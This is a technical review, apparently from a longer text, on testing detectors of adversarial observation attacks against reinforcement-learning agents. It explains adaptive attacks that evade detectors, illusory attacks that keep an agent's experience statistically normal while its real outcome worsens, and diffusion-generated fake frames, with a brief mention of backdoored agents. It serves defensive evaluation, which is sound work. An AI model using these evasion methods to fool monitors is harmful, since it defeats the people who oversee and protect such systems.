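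If the threshold stayed the same within a column, the percentages in that column can still be compared, and a lower one means the detector flagged that attack less often. Comparing percentages across columns is unsafe because the FPR may differ between detectors and between games. The paper suggests that perturbations may be easier to detect in more complex games, but a threshold that allowed a higher FPR in those games would also raise the detection rate.

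To fill this gap, the paper would need to report each detector's actual false-positive rate on new clean data. *PASA* (2024), a study of image detectors, plots this rate against targets of 1%, 5% and 10%.

Differences in perturbation size may also explain some of the results. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* describes AAT's perturbations as minimal and those of the other attacks as clearly visible by comparison. AAT may therefore avoid detection because its perturbations are smaller rather than because they depend on the history of the game. Testing all the attacks with perturbations of the same Euclidean length would help settle this.

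How much a low detection rate matters also depends on how much damage the attack does. AdvRL-GAN had the lowest detection rates in Pong, but with full access to the DQN policy it lowered the agent's score only from 19.8 to −12.4, while AAT lowered it to −21.0. FGSM lowered the score to −20.3 with access to the policy but only to 18.4 without it. The paper doesn't say which version it used to test the detectors. If it used the version without access, EPS-AD's 83% detection rate on FGSM in Pong mostly measures how well it detects perturbations that barely affect the agent's score.

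### Choosing a set of test attacks

A test set should include at least one attack that works within a fixed budget and at least one that searches for a small sufficient change. An attack's name doesn't always show which kind it is. *GraphRectify* (2026), a study of image detectors, uses four attacks: FGSM, PGD, a stronger automatic version of PGD, and a "CW-style" attack. The last uses a margin between logits, as CW does, but it takes 40 steps within a fixed budget and doesn't minimize the perturbation, so all four are fixed-budget attacks. A detector like OAO, which fails against the smallest sufficient changes, might do well on all of them.

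Each fixed-budget attack needs to be run at several budgets. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) runs its attacks on image classifiers at 8/255 and 16/255 and also gives the number of iterations, the confidence and the other settings for Carlini and Wagner's method, enough detail for others to repeat the test. Those budgets would be a poor choice for Atari agents, because the smaller one is about 30 times the 0.001 that often halves an undefended agent's score. A better range starts at the smallest budget that does serious harm and rises until the perturbation is easy to see. For Carlini and Wagner's method, the tester can instead vary the confidence and report the resulting perturbation lengths.

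To show that an attack is harmful, the tester has to run it on the undefended agent for whole episodes and report the return, because an attack can change most of the agent's actions and do little harm. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) tests attacks on an agent that controls a building's battery. Without an attack, the agent cut the building's electricity consumption to 0.88 times what it would be without the agent. An untargeted attack changed about 99% of the agent's actions but raised consumption only to 0.91 times that baseline, because most of the new actions were close to the old ones. An attack that aimed for the worst action at every step raised consumption to 3.27 times the baseline, but it needed perturbations about ten times as large, which shifted temperature readings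 by several degrees.

The attacker's objective affects how much harm an attack does, even at a fixed budget. Against another agent for the same building, ordinary PGD with a budget of 0.05 raised consumption to 1.02. Broda-Milian and colleagues then redirected PGD towards making the agent charge when it should discharge and vice versa, which raised consumption to 1.24 with the same budget. If an attack does little harm, a tester should therefore try a better objective before dropping the attack or raising the budget.

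Random noise of the same length as the attack perturbation is a useful control. In the battery task, noise of up to 0.2 per value had no significant effect on the agent, so an alarm about it would be a false alarm for most purposes. If a detector flags random noise as often as an attack of the same length, it is probably responding to the size of the change rather than to anything specific to attacks, and it may miss a smaller perturbation that does more harm.

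These requirements lead to a fairly short list for an Atari agent:

| Perturbation | What to vary | What it helps to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Budget | Whether detection depends on size |
| PGD or MI-FGSM | The same budgets | The effect of more steps |
| Carlini and Wagner | Confidence, from zero upwards | Whether detection needs a large margin |
| Elastic Net | Weight on the summed change | Whether sparse changes escape |
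| Random noise | Length, matched to the attacks | Whether the detector only measures size |

None of these attacks accounts for the detector, so the test also needs an adaptive attack, designed to fool both the policy and the detector at once.

For the attacks in the table, every detector should receive the same perturbed observations. *GraphRectify* uses the same examples and random starting points for all its detectors, so luck in the attack can't favour one of them. Sharing observations also makes small differences easier to confirm. Suppose two detectors catch 92% and 90% of 1,000 perturbed observations. If each had an independent sample, the gap would be only about 1.6 standard errors, which could well be chance. If both judged the same 1,000 independent observations and disagreed on 40, with the better one catching 30 of those, the gap would be about 3.2 standard errors.

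## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

A TPR measured on FGSM or DeepFool is only an upper estimate of a detector's security. Those attacks try to change the policy's action and do nothing to avoid detection. An attacker who knows about the detector will look for harmful perturbations that it misses. If $\mathcal A$ is the set of all harmful attacks open to that attacker, the rate that matters is

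$$\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{worst}}=\min_{A\in\mathcal A}\mathrm{TPR}(A).$$

A tester who tries only some of these attacks will get this minimum or a higher value. In an adaptive test, the tester designs the attack around the detector to try to get closer to the minimum.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) classifies attackers by what they know. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector, as ready-made attacks simulate. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender built the detector but has to attack a substitute. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector itself. Perfect knowledge is a realistic assumption for SO-INRD because the detector has no trained parts of its own, so anyone with the policy's weights and a copy of the game can estimate the clean mean and standard deviation.

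Most adaptive attacks add the detection score to the attacker's objective. The attacker then minimises

$$J(s_{\text{adv}})+\lambda\,d(s_{\text{adv}}),$$

where $J$ is low when the policy prefers the wrong action, $d$ is the detection score and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If $\lambda$ is too small, the detector flags the result. If it is too large, the action doesn't change. The measured TPR therefore depends on how well the tester searched as well as on the detector.

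### What happened to image detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors for image classifiers and got past all of them. The most resistant was the dropout detector, the kind that Lin and colleagues later compared with visual foresight. On small colour photographs, it caught 95% of perturbations from a ready-made attack. It still caught 60% of the adversarial images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They traced this failure to the attack's objective, whose terms varied too much in size for the search to work. With a different objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. It needed perturbations about five times as large on the photographs, but these were still invisible.

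By 2020, adaptive tests had become normal, but they were still too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences, nearly all of which had been adaptively tested by their inventors. Stronger attacks circumvented all thirteen, including OAO and the detector of Yu, Hu and colleagues, the two methods that inspired FO-INRD. Yu, Hu and colleagues had attacked their detector with an objective made of four separate terms, which is very hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues used a much simpler search between the original image and a strongly adversarial one, and reduced the classifier's accuracy on small photographs to 0% without a single detection.

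### Feature matching

OAO flags an input when noise shifts the odds unusually far from the preferred class. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD, a standard image attack, leaves the wrong class too far ahead, while other standard attacks, which search for the smallest change, leave the image so close to a boundary that noise often changes the class. They aimed for something in between with feature matching, which takes an ordinary image of another class and looks for a perturbation that gives the attacked image the same logits.

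The attack fooled the classifier every time. OAO caught 17% of the attack images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten, compared with the 71% reported in the paper that introduced it. OAO did worse with ten sources because it needs looser thresholds to keep the same overall false-positive rate. When the attack also averaged over the noise, OAO caught none of the images.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen repeated the test on Atari agents, matching the logits to those of a clean observation on which the policy prefers a different action. The table gives the TPR in per cent at 1% FPR. The published results omit Pong.

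| Detector | River Raid | Road Runner | Alien | Seaquest | Boxing | Robotank | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-INRD | 88.2 | 86.3 | 90.2 | 95.5 | 98.8 | 89.8 | 91.5 |
| OAO | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

OAO detects the attack no better than random flagging. SO-INRD appears to resist it, but this is weak evidence in its favour, because in the same six games it caught only 86% of perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's ready-made method, which does not take the detector into account. In Seaquest, it caught only 72% of them.

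Feature matching is the wrong attack for SO-INRD. It controls the policy's output at one observation, but SO-INRD measures how the loss changes over a step away from that observation, and this change can be completely different for two observations with identical logits. Tramèr and colleagues warn against reusing an attack designed for another defence, and suggest treating the result as only a sanity check.

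### Penalising the detection score

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen therefore designed an attack on SO-INRD itself. They added its score $\mathcal L$ to Carlini and Wagner's objective:

$$\min_{s_{\text{adv}}}\;c\cdot J(s_{\text{adv}})+\lVert s_{\text{adv}}-s\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\mathcal L(s_{\text{adv}})$$

Perturbed observations tend to have higher scores than clean ones, so the extra term pushes the score back down. For FO-INRD, whose score depends on random noise, they averaged over 50 noise samples. These are the TPRs at 1% FPR, again in per cent:

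| Detector | River Raid | Road Runner | Alien | Seaquest | Boxing | Pong | Robotank | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-INRD | 65.0 | 84.9 | 44.5 | 38.1 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 65.7 | 62.9 |
| FO-INRD | 34.6 | 34.8 | 35.1 | 19.3 | 62.1 | 32.5 | 9.7 | 32.6 |

SO-INRD's mean detection rate falls from 86% on the ready-made version of the attack to 63% on the adaptive one, so it misses about two and a half times as many perturbations. FO-INRD's falls from 55% to 33%. The size of the drop varies widely between games. SO-INRD falls from 94.5% to 44.5% in Alien but loses only about six points in Robotank. Alien has SO-INRD's second-highest rate on the ready-made attack and its second-lowest on the adaptive one, so a detector can do well against the first and still do poorly against the second.

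This search was extensive by the standards of the field. It ran for up to 30,000 iterations and covered a grid of values for the learning rate, the confidence and $\lambda$. For comparison, *USAD* (2026), a study of image detectors, runs its adaptive version of Carlini and Wagner's attack for 200 steps with every weight fixed in advance.

Even so, there are specific reasons to think that a better attack would lower SO-INRD's 63%:

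- The objective always rewards a lower score, but SO-INRD also flags scores that are unusually low. The attack may have pushed some observations out of the normal range on the other side. An objective that stopped rewarding reductions once the score looked normal would avoid this. The study doesn't report how many detections came from the lower tail.
- SO-INRD's score uses the sign of the gradient, which gives a search nothing to follow. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen substituted an approximate gradient. They also tried removing the sign from the attack's version of the score, which worked much less well, so the choice of approximation clearly matters.
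- If the policy uses ReLUs, the score depends largely on where the loss bends, and a gradient computed at one point contains little information about bends further away. Tramèr and colleagues met a similar problem with a defence whose loss was extremely jagged. Averaging gradients over many nearby points reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to zero.
- In Pong, SO-INRD caught 73.6% of Elastic Net's ready-made perturbations, barely more than the 71.2% it caught under the adaptive attack. A version of Elastic Net that also penalises the score is an obvious test, and the study doesn't include one.

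Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen interpret the remaining detections differently. They see a fundamental trade-off between changing the action and keeping the score low, and cite Proposition 3.4 in support. But the proposition describes an attacker who minimises the loss plus a distance penalty. Once the attacker adds $\lambda\mathcal L$, the same proof gives only

$$\lambda_{\min}\!\big(\nabla_s^2J\big)\ \ge\ -\beta-\lambda\Lambda,$$

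where $\Lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of $\mathcal L$ at the solution. Nothing limits $\Lambda$ in advance, so the proposition doesn't rule out a successful evasion. The evidence for a trade-off is the search itself.

### Why a failed search proves little

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that adding the objectives of fooling the classifier and evading the detector together is often a poor way to search. The attack can use most of its perturbation budget making an image look extremely innocent to the detector while the classifier still labels it correctly. This "perturbation waste" looks like a trade-off between the two goals even when a perturbation that achieves both exists. They instead work at each step only on the goal that the attack has not yet met. One variant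 also removes the part of each step that would undo progress on the other goal.

They tried this on four image detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table compares the attack success that the original papers reported with the success of the better variant, at 5% FPR and a budget of 0.01 per pixel value:

| Detector | Success in the original paper | Success of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% |
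| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | at most 9% | 93% |
| Steganalysis (SPAM features) | 3% | 99% |

Both columns used the same detectors, apart from a partial reimplementation of the steganalysis detector. Even the two new variants could differ widely, with success rates of 83% and 37% on Dense Layer Analysis.

If an adaptive attack does less damage than an ordinary one, the search for the strongest attack has failed, because an attacker who knows the defence can always use the ordinary attack. Xiong and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against their detector and denoiser for simulated robots, and compared the return with the return under ordinary attacks. The changes ranged from a fall of 28% to a rise of 63%, and the return rose in more than half of the 40 cases. Xiong and colleagues attribute the increases to the difficulty of fooling a randomised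 detector and the policy together. That may well be why the search failed, but the robots' worst-case return is still no higher than their return under the ordinary attacks.

### The condition on impact

To get the results for SO-INRD and FO-INRD, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen searched for the lowest TPR only among settings in which the attack kept at least 90% of its impact.

Some such limit is necessary to rule out harmless perturbations, but a fixed one can also exclude the attacks that a real attacker would prefer. Consider two invented settings, and suppose for simplicity that detection is independent of whether the action changes:

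| Setting | Changes the action | TPR | Changes the action undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 63% | 33% |
| B | 60% | 15% | 51% |

If the ordinary attack always changes the action, setting A loses 10% of its impact and qualifies. Setting B loses 40% and is excluded, although it succeeds undetected much more often. The published 63% is therefore the lowest TPR found among attacks that remain almost as strong as the original. An attacker who accepts a weaker effect may evade the detector considerably more often, but the study gives no TPRs for attacks beyond the limit.

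The meaning of "impact" is also slightly unclear. The study describes the success rate as how often the agent chooses a non-optimal action, but states the limit as one on the policy's performance, which could mean the game score. These measures can differ because a few well-timed wrong actions can ruin a game of Pong.

### Scoring evasion and harm together

The simplest way to avoid an arbitrary limit is to count an attempt as successful only if it both fools the classifier and escapes detection. Bryniarski and colleagues define the attack success rate at $N$, or SR@$N$, as the share of attempts that do both when the detector's FPR is $N$%. For a policy, the tester sets the detector's threshold on clean observations, attacks a fixed set of observations, and counts those where the action changes and the detector does not flag the attack.

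Suppose the threshold gives an FPR of 1% and the tester attacks 1,000 observations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action changes | 560 | 340 | 900 |
| Action stays the same | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

The success rate at 1% FPR is 340 out of 1,000, or 34%. The two figures usually reported, here a 90% chance of changing the action and a TPR of 63%, aren't enough to calculate this rate, because they allow anywhere from 270 to 370 undetected successes. Weak perturbations no longer need a special rule, because they count as failures.

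The adaptive TPR in this example can overstate how many perturbations the detector would catch. SO-INRD always gives the same observation the same score, so an attacker with full knowledge can compute the score in advance and send only perturbations that the detector would miss. The attacker in the example would alter only the 340 observations where the attack succeeds undetected. The detector's TPR on the perturbations it receives would then be zero, not 63%. The defence would still have cut the attack rate from 100% to 34%, but attacks at lower rates have ruined games. FO-INRD draws fresh noise each time, so an attacker can only estimate whether a perturbation will pass.

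For agents, a changed action is only a proxy for harm. Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it holds the agent to a low return, runs in real time and evades known detectors. Broda-Milian and colleagues call an attack on their battery controller feasible only if the altered readings look plausible and the controller's performance drops significantly. They propose reducing the attack's budget until the readings pass a statistical test, then assessing the remaining harm.

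A tester can apply the same idea to episodes by setting the threshold so that, for example, 1% of clean episodes raise an alarm. The attack's success rate is then the share of attacked episodes in which the return falls below a stated level before any alarm. This takes more runs than testing single observations, but it directly measures what an operator wants to prevent.

An AUC can't replace a true-positive rate (TPR) measured at a fixed low false-positive rate (FPR). In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) include adaptive attacks in their tests of a detector for backdoored agents, which behave normally until a hidden trigger appears. Their main result for triggers placed in the observation is an average AUC of 0.856. If the detector's scores for clean and triggered cases were normally distributed with equal variance, that AUC would correspond to a TPR of only about 20% at 1% FPR.

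### Tramèr's reduction

A failed attack proves little about a detector's robustness, so it helps to have a way of judging a detector's results without finding a better attack. Tramèr (2022) provides one in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, by proving that a detector robust to perturbations of size $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size $\epsilon/2$.

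Call a classifier with a detector robust at a clean input $x$ if it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every input within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The new classifier has no option to reject. Given an input $\hat x$, it works as follows:

1. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, output the label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and output that input's label.

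Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the label is correct, because $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search will find something, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ and the detector accepts it. Whatever input $x'$ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon,$$

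so its label is correct too. ∎

The argument resembles one about error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The classifier is too slow to use in practice, because it must search every input within a given distance of an image, but it is useful for checking a detector's claimed robustness. Researchers have studied robust classifiers for years and know roughly how good they are. If a detector's claimed robustness implies a far better classifier, then either the detector is an accidental breakthrough or, more likely, it has not yet been tested against a strong attack.

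To apply the check to published error rates, Tramèr uses the bound

$$\text{robust error}\le\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{FNR}+R,$$

where FNR is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector misses and $R$ is the classifier's ordinary error rate. One detector had an FPR of 20%, an FNR of 19% and an ordinary error rate of 5% for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 4. This implies a classifier with at least 56% accuracy for perturbations of length up to 2, when the best known classifier achieved 10%. Of the fourteen detectors that Tramèr examined, twelve implied a classifier well beyond the best then available.

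OAO was one of the two detectors that passed the check. Its published results implied 66% accuracy, below the 79% that existing classifiers already reached. Feature matching had still broken it completely, so passing the check is no evidence that a detector is secure, though failing it is a reason to suspect one.

A very slow robust classifier might be much easier to build than a fast one, in which case it would not be surprising that a robust detector implies one. Tramèr responds that lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computation, and the construction needs no extra data. This response is weaker for agents, which can generate practically unlimited data in a simulator.

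### What carries over to policies

The proof carries over easily. The label becomes the action the policy prefers on the clean observation, so the ordinary error rate $R$ is zero by definition. A detector with 1% FPR and a worst-case success rate of 4% within a budget of 0.002 would imply that a slow policy exists that keeps its action on at least 95% of observations at a budget of 0.001. If the best hardened policies for that game kept their action on only 60% of observations at that budget, the detector's result would be hard to believe.

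Nobody can run this check on SO-INRD's published results, because the study doesn't state perturbation sizes and Carlini and Wagner's method has no fixed budget. There are also fewer results to compare an agent with, because work on hardened policies usually reports the return, which doesn't show how often an attack changed the action. To use the reduction, a tester would need to measure how often a hardened policy keeps its action at half the detector's budget.

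The proof also treats each observation separately, so it applies directly to SO-INRD, which uses only the current observation. A detector that uses earlier frames can reject an observation because it doesn't fit them, so the search has to hold those frames fixed. If the attacker has already altered them, the detector may reject even the clean observation, and the step of the proof that relies on finding that observation no longer works.

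## Attacks that stay consistent over time, and the limit on any detector

A detector that remembers earlier observations can flag one that doesn't follow from them, such as a ball that jumps across the screen. An attacker can avoid this by altering the whole sequence, so that the ball appears to move normally along a path it isn't taking. If altered sequences resemble clean ones closely enough, no detector can reliably tell them apart. A short calculation gives the highest true-positive rate any detector could reach.

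### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, compare the trajectories that an agent experiences with and without an attacker. A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of observations the agent receives and actions it takes. Let $P(\tau)$ be its probability in a clean run and $Q(\tau)$ its probability under attack. To compare the two distributions, they use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure that AD³ applies to pairs of actions:

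$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}.$$

This divergence is the average, over clean runs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the trajectory is without the attacker than with it. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

An $\epsilon$-illusory attack minimizes the agent's return while keeping the divergence at or below $\epsilon$. A perfect illusory attack has a divergence of zero. The true state of the environment is not part of $\tau$, so the attacker can worsen the true outcome as long as the agent's own experience stays statistically normal.

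Their smallest example is a game with a single decision. The game starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and each state has a different right action. The published returns imply that the right action earns 2 in state A and 0.5 in state B, and that the wrong one earns nothing. An agent that sees the true state therefore earns 1 on average.

An attacker who always shows the wrong state cuts the return to 0. But the agent now sees A in two thirds of games instead of one third, which gives a divergence of

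$$\tfrac13\log\tfrac{1/3}{2/3}+\tfrac23\log\tfrac{2/3}{1/3}=\tfrac13\log 2\approx0.23\text{ nats}.$$

(Franzmeyer and colleagues put it at about 0.11. Base-10 logarithms, which give 0.10, may explain most of the difference.) The perfect illusory attack is slightly less greedy:

| True state | State shown | Share of games | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | A | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | B | 1/3 | 0.5 |

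The agent sees A in a third of games and B in two thirds, as it would without an attacker, so the attack can't be detected from what the agent sees. The agent's average return is 1/6, which means the attack does five sixths of the possible damage.

The same idea works on simulated machines. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, the starting positions are symmetric. The attacker mirrors the first observation, so a pole leaning left appears to lean right. The attacker then runs a private simulation from the mirrored start, feeds it the agent's actions, and shows the agent the result, so the agent balances the simulated pole while the real one falls.

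To create attacks with a small but nonzero divergence, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the attacker by reinforcement learning. They penalised it for showing observations far from those expected under the physics, given the previous observation shown and the agent's action. The penalty grew when the attacker exceeded its limit and shrank when it stayed below.

### Tests on a detector and on people

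Franzmeyer and colleagues gave the agents a detector that uses a CUSUM to add up a learned dynamics model's prediction errors, and set it to flag about 3% of clean episodes. Each table cell gives the share of episodes flagged and the agent's average return over 1,000 episodes. The ordinary attack is also learned, but has no limit on divergence.

| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | $\epsilon$-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
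|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%, −189 | 100%, −1,387 | 3.6%, −980 | 3.0%, −1,205 |
| CartPole | 3.2%, 500 | 100%, 9 | 3.7%, 11 | 3.1%, 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%, 2,595 | 100%, −1,644 | 0%, −241 | 2.9%, 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8%, 958 | 95.6%, −762 | 1.6%, −261 | 3.1%, 679 |

The detector flagged perfect illusory attacks about as often as clean episodes, as the theory requires. In CartPole, however, the attack leaves one clue. The episode ends when the real pole falls, after about 30 steps, while the agent's observations still show a balanced pole. A detector that checked for this mismatch would catch the attack, but only after the pole had fallen.

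The results for $\epsilon$-illusory attacks are weaker evidence about detectors in general, because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the limit for each task to this detector's sensitivity. Another detector might do better. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1% of clean episodes but none of the attacked ones, which looked more normal than the clean ones. An alarm for suspiciously low scores might have caught some of them.

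Ten graduate students also watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole and judged whether each showed the same system as an unattacked introductory video. They called 34% of the unattacked videos different, 81% of those under the ordinary attack, and 32% of those under the $\epsilon$-illusory attack. The rates for unattacked and $\epsilon$-illusory videos are indistinguishable, but a study this small could easily miss a difference of several percentage points. The CartPole clips were only ten frames long, which gave viewers little chance to notice a difference. The viewers' 34% false-positive rate also means that people can't replace a detector set to a 1% false-positive rate.

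### The highest true-positive rate any detector can reach

A detector, however complicated, sorts trajectories into a flagged set $F$ and the rest. Its FPR is $P(F)$ and its TPR is $Q(F)$. These rates obey

$$\mathrm{FPR}\log\frac{\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}}+(1-\mathrm{FPR})\log\frac{1-\mathrm{FPR}}{1-\mathrm{TPR}}\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The left-hand side is the KL divergence between the distributions of the detector's output (flag or no flag) with and without an attack. The inequality holds because reducing a trajectory to a single yes or no cannot add information.

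*Proof.* The logarithm is concave, so the average of $\log(Q/P)$ over the flagged trajectories, weighted by $P$, is at most the logarithm of the average. This gives

$$\sum_{\tau\in F}P(\tau)\log\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}\ \ge\ P(F)\log\frac{P(F)}{Q(F)}.$$

The same holds for the trajectories outside $F$, and adding the two inequalities gives the result. If the detector uses random numbers, they can be treated as part of the trajectory. They have the same distribution with and without an attack, so they add nothing to the divergence. ∎

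This is a case of the data-processing inequality. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, build on it in their study of vehicles and other machines that steer by camera. They measure the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which averages over attacked runs and gives a stricter cap. Solving both versions at an FPR of 1% gives the second and third columns of this table:

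| Divergence in nats | Highest TPR, limit on $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ | Highest TPR, limit on $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ | Best TPR for two bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 3.1% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 12.8% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 65.4% | 36% | 18% |

No detector that uses only the agent's observations and actions can exceed these caps. By the same calculation, catching 90% of attacks at 1% FPR requires $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ to be at least 2.2 nats.

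The best detector for a particular attack may fall far short of the cap. The last column assumes that clean and attacked data follow bell curves with the same spread. In the single-decision game, the attack that always shows the wrong state has a divergence of 0.23 nats, which gives a cap of 24%. The best possible detector at 1% FPR catches only 2% of attacked games, because state A, the most suspicious observation, is only twice as likely under attack as in a clean game.

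When the divergence is zero, the inequality implies that the TPR equals the FPR, so a detector set to 1% FPR would miss 99% of attacks. Franzmeyer and colleagues write that both error rates then equal one half, but that is the special case of a detector that decides by tossing a fair coin.

#### How evidence builds up

The decision unit matters here too, because small differences accumulate. The KL divergence of a whole trajectory is the sum of the average divergences added at each step. If an attack adds 0.001 nats per step, a detector that judges one step at a time can have a TPR of at most 1.5% at 1% FPR. Over a 1,000-step episode, the divergence totals 1 nat, and a detector that judges whole episodes can have a TPR of at most 65% at the same FPR.

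Repeated games have the same effect. Suppose an attacker always shows the wrong state in the single-decision game. An operator who counts how often state A appears in 20 games, and raises an alarm at 12 or more, would get an FPR of 1.3% and a TPR of 81%. The count would be useless against the perfect illusory attack, however many games were played. To stay hidden indefinitely, an attacker therefore has to limit the total divergence, as Khazraei and colleagues require, rather than the divergence per step.

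#### Using the limit in practice

The divergence is hard to calculate for video. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that the error of a standard density estimate shrinks only as $N^{-4/(4+d)}$ with $N$ samples of $d$ values. Halving the error would take about 38 times as much data for the 17 sensor readings of HalfCheetah, and is infeasible for the 28,224 values of an Atari stack. The caps are therefore most useful for attacks whose divergence is known from their construction, such as perfect illusory attacks.

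A high divergence doesn't guarantee that existing detectors will catch an attack. If clean Atari frames always reach the network as 8-bit brightness levels, changing every value by 0.001 produces numbers that never occur in a clean run. The divergence is then infinite, and a simple check for impossible values would catch every such attack without a false alarm, but a detector that measures something else could still miss them all.

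### SHIFT: realistic frames from a diffusion model

An attacker can simulate a mirrored CartPole with four numbers per step, but faking a video game requires realistic images. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025) introduces SHIFT, which generates these images with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image in several steps. The model learns from clean play to generate the next frame from the previous frames and actions. During an attack, SHIFT steers the model towards frames that make the agent choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state, and that an autoencoder trained on clean play can reconstruct well.

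SHIFT has two variants. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and changes something that matters in the current frame, for example by adding a car to the road in Freeway or removing a pedestrian from a driving scene. SHIFT-I continues the false history that the agent has already seen. For example, it can show a driving agent that the car has passed a crossing when the pedestrian is still in front of the car.

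PGD hardly affected the Freeway agent that removes noise from its observations, which scored about 30, but the agent's score fell to 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. SHIFT's frames also had the lowest autoencoder errors, at less than a third of PGD's, but that comparison favours SHIFT because it uses the same kind of autoencoder error to guide its frames.

#### What the detection tests measured

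The study tried two alarm rules in Freeway. Both use the Wasserstein distance between consecutive frames, which measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one frame into the next. One rule raises an alarm when three distances in a row exceed the clean median by more than five times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. The other applies a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test to the distances.

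The two rules gave the same result on every attack. They flagged all four attacks with a budget of 15/255, and MinBest at 1/255. They missed both SHIFT variants, and also missed PGD and PA-AD at 1/255, a one-degree rotation, and a small shift of the image. PGD is not designed to stay consistent over time, so missing SHIFT is as much evidence that the rules are weak as that SHIFT is hard to detect. A rule that compares neighbouring frames will have trouble with a rotation or a shift, because the alteration is the same in both frames.

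The results are also hard to interpret because the study set the thresholds by hand and reported only whether each rule detected each attack, without an FPR. In its main comparison, the average distance between frames was 0.00088 for MinBest at 1/255 and 0.00089 for SHIFT-O, yet the rules flagged MinBest and missed SHIFT-O. With differences this small, a slightly different threshold might have reversed the outcome. A test at 1% FPR on clean episodes would show whether the rules have any power against SHIFT.

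A third test used DIRE, a method for recognising images made by diffusion models. The DIRE classifier flagged 95–98% of ordinary diffusion-generated frames from Pong and Freeway, but only 3–5% of SHIFT's. The study suggests that steering the model makes its frames harder to reconstruct, and DIRE is more likely to classify such images as real. The classifier was trained on clean frames and ordinary generated ones. A defender who knew about SHIFT could also train it on SHIFT's frames, but the study doesn't report how well that would work.

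#### Smooth perturbations are not the same as plausible ones

Some attack studies measure stealth by how little the perturbation changes from frame to frame. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks agents that remember earlier frames, and smooths the perturbation over time. In Pong, the attack lowered the score from 21 to 3, and the perturbation changed by 0.39 per frame on average, compared with 4 to 17 for attacks that compute each frame's perturbation separately. The study didn't test any detectors. A fixed pattern added to every frame would score a perfect zero on this measure, but a detector might still recognise it from a single frame.

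Their comparison includes an attack labelled "Illusory", which cut the score by only 24% in Pong and 17% in a walking task. But every attack there could change each pixel by at most 24/255. The perfect illusory attack needs to replace the whole observation, so these figures are weak evidence of what it could do.

### Surprise in a world model

*Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, November 2026) measures more clearly how much consistency helps an attacker, because it reports detection at a fixed FPR for the same detector. The system under attack is LeWorldModel, which encodes each camera image as 192 numbers and predicts how they will change with the agent's actions. A planner then searches for actions whose predicted outcome is close to the encoding of a goal image. The alarm score, called surprise, is the squared distance between the predicted encoding and the encoding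 of the image that arrives. Although the system uses a planner rather than a trained policy, its alarm works like the prediction-based detectors for reinforcement-learning agents.

The main task is to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The attacker changes each pixel by at most 4/255 so that the encoder represents the block as being somewhere else. Attacking the camera images this way lowered the planner's success rate from about 87% to 35%. Random noise of up to 8/255 had no noticeable effect.

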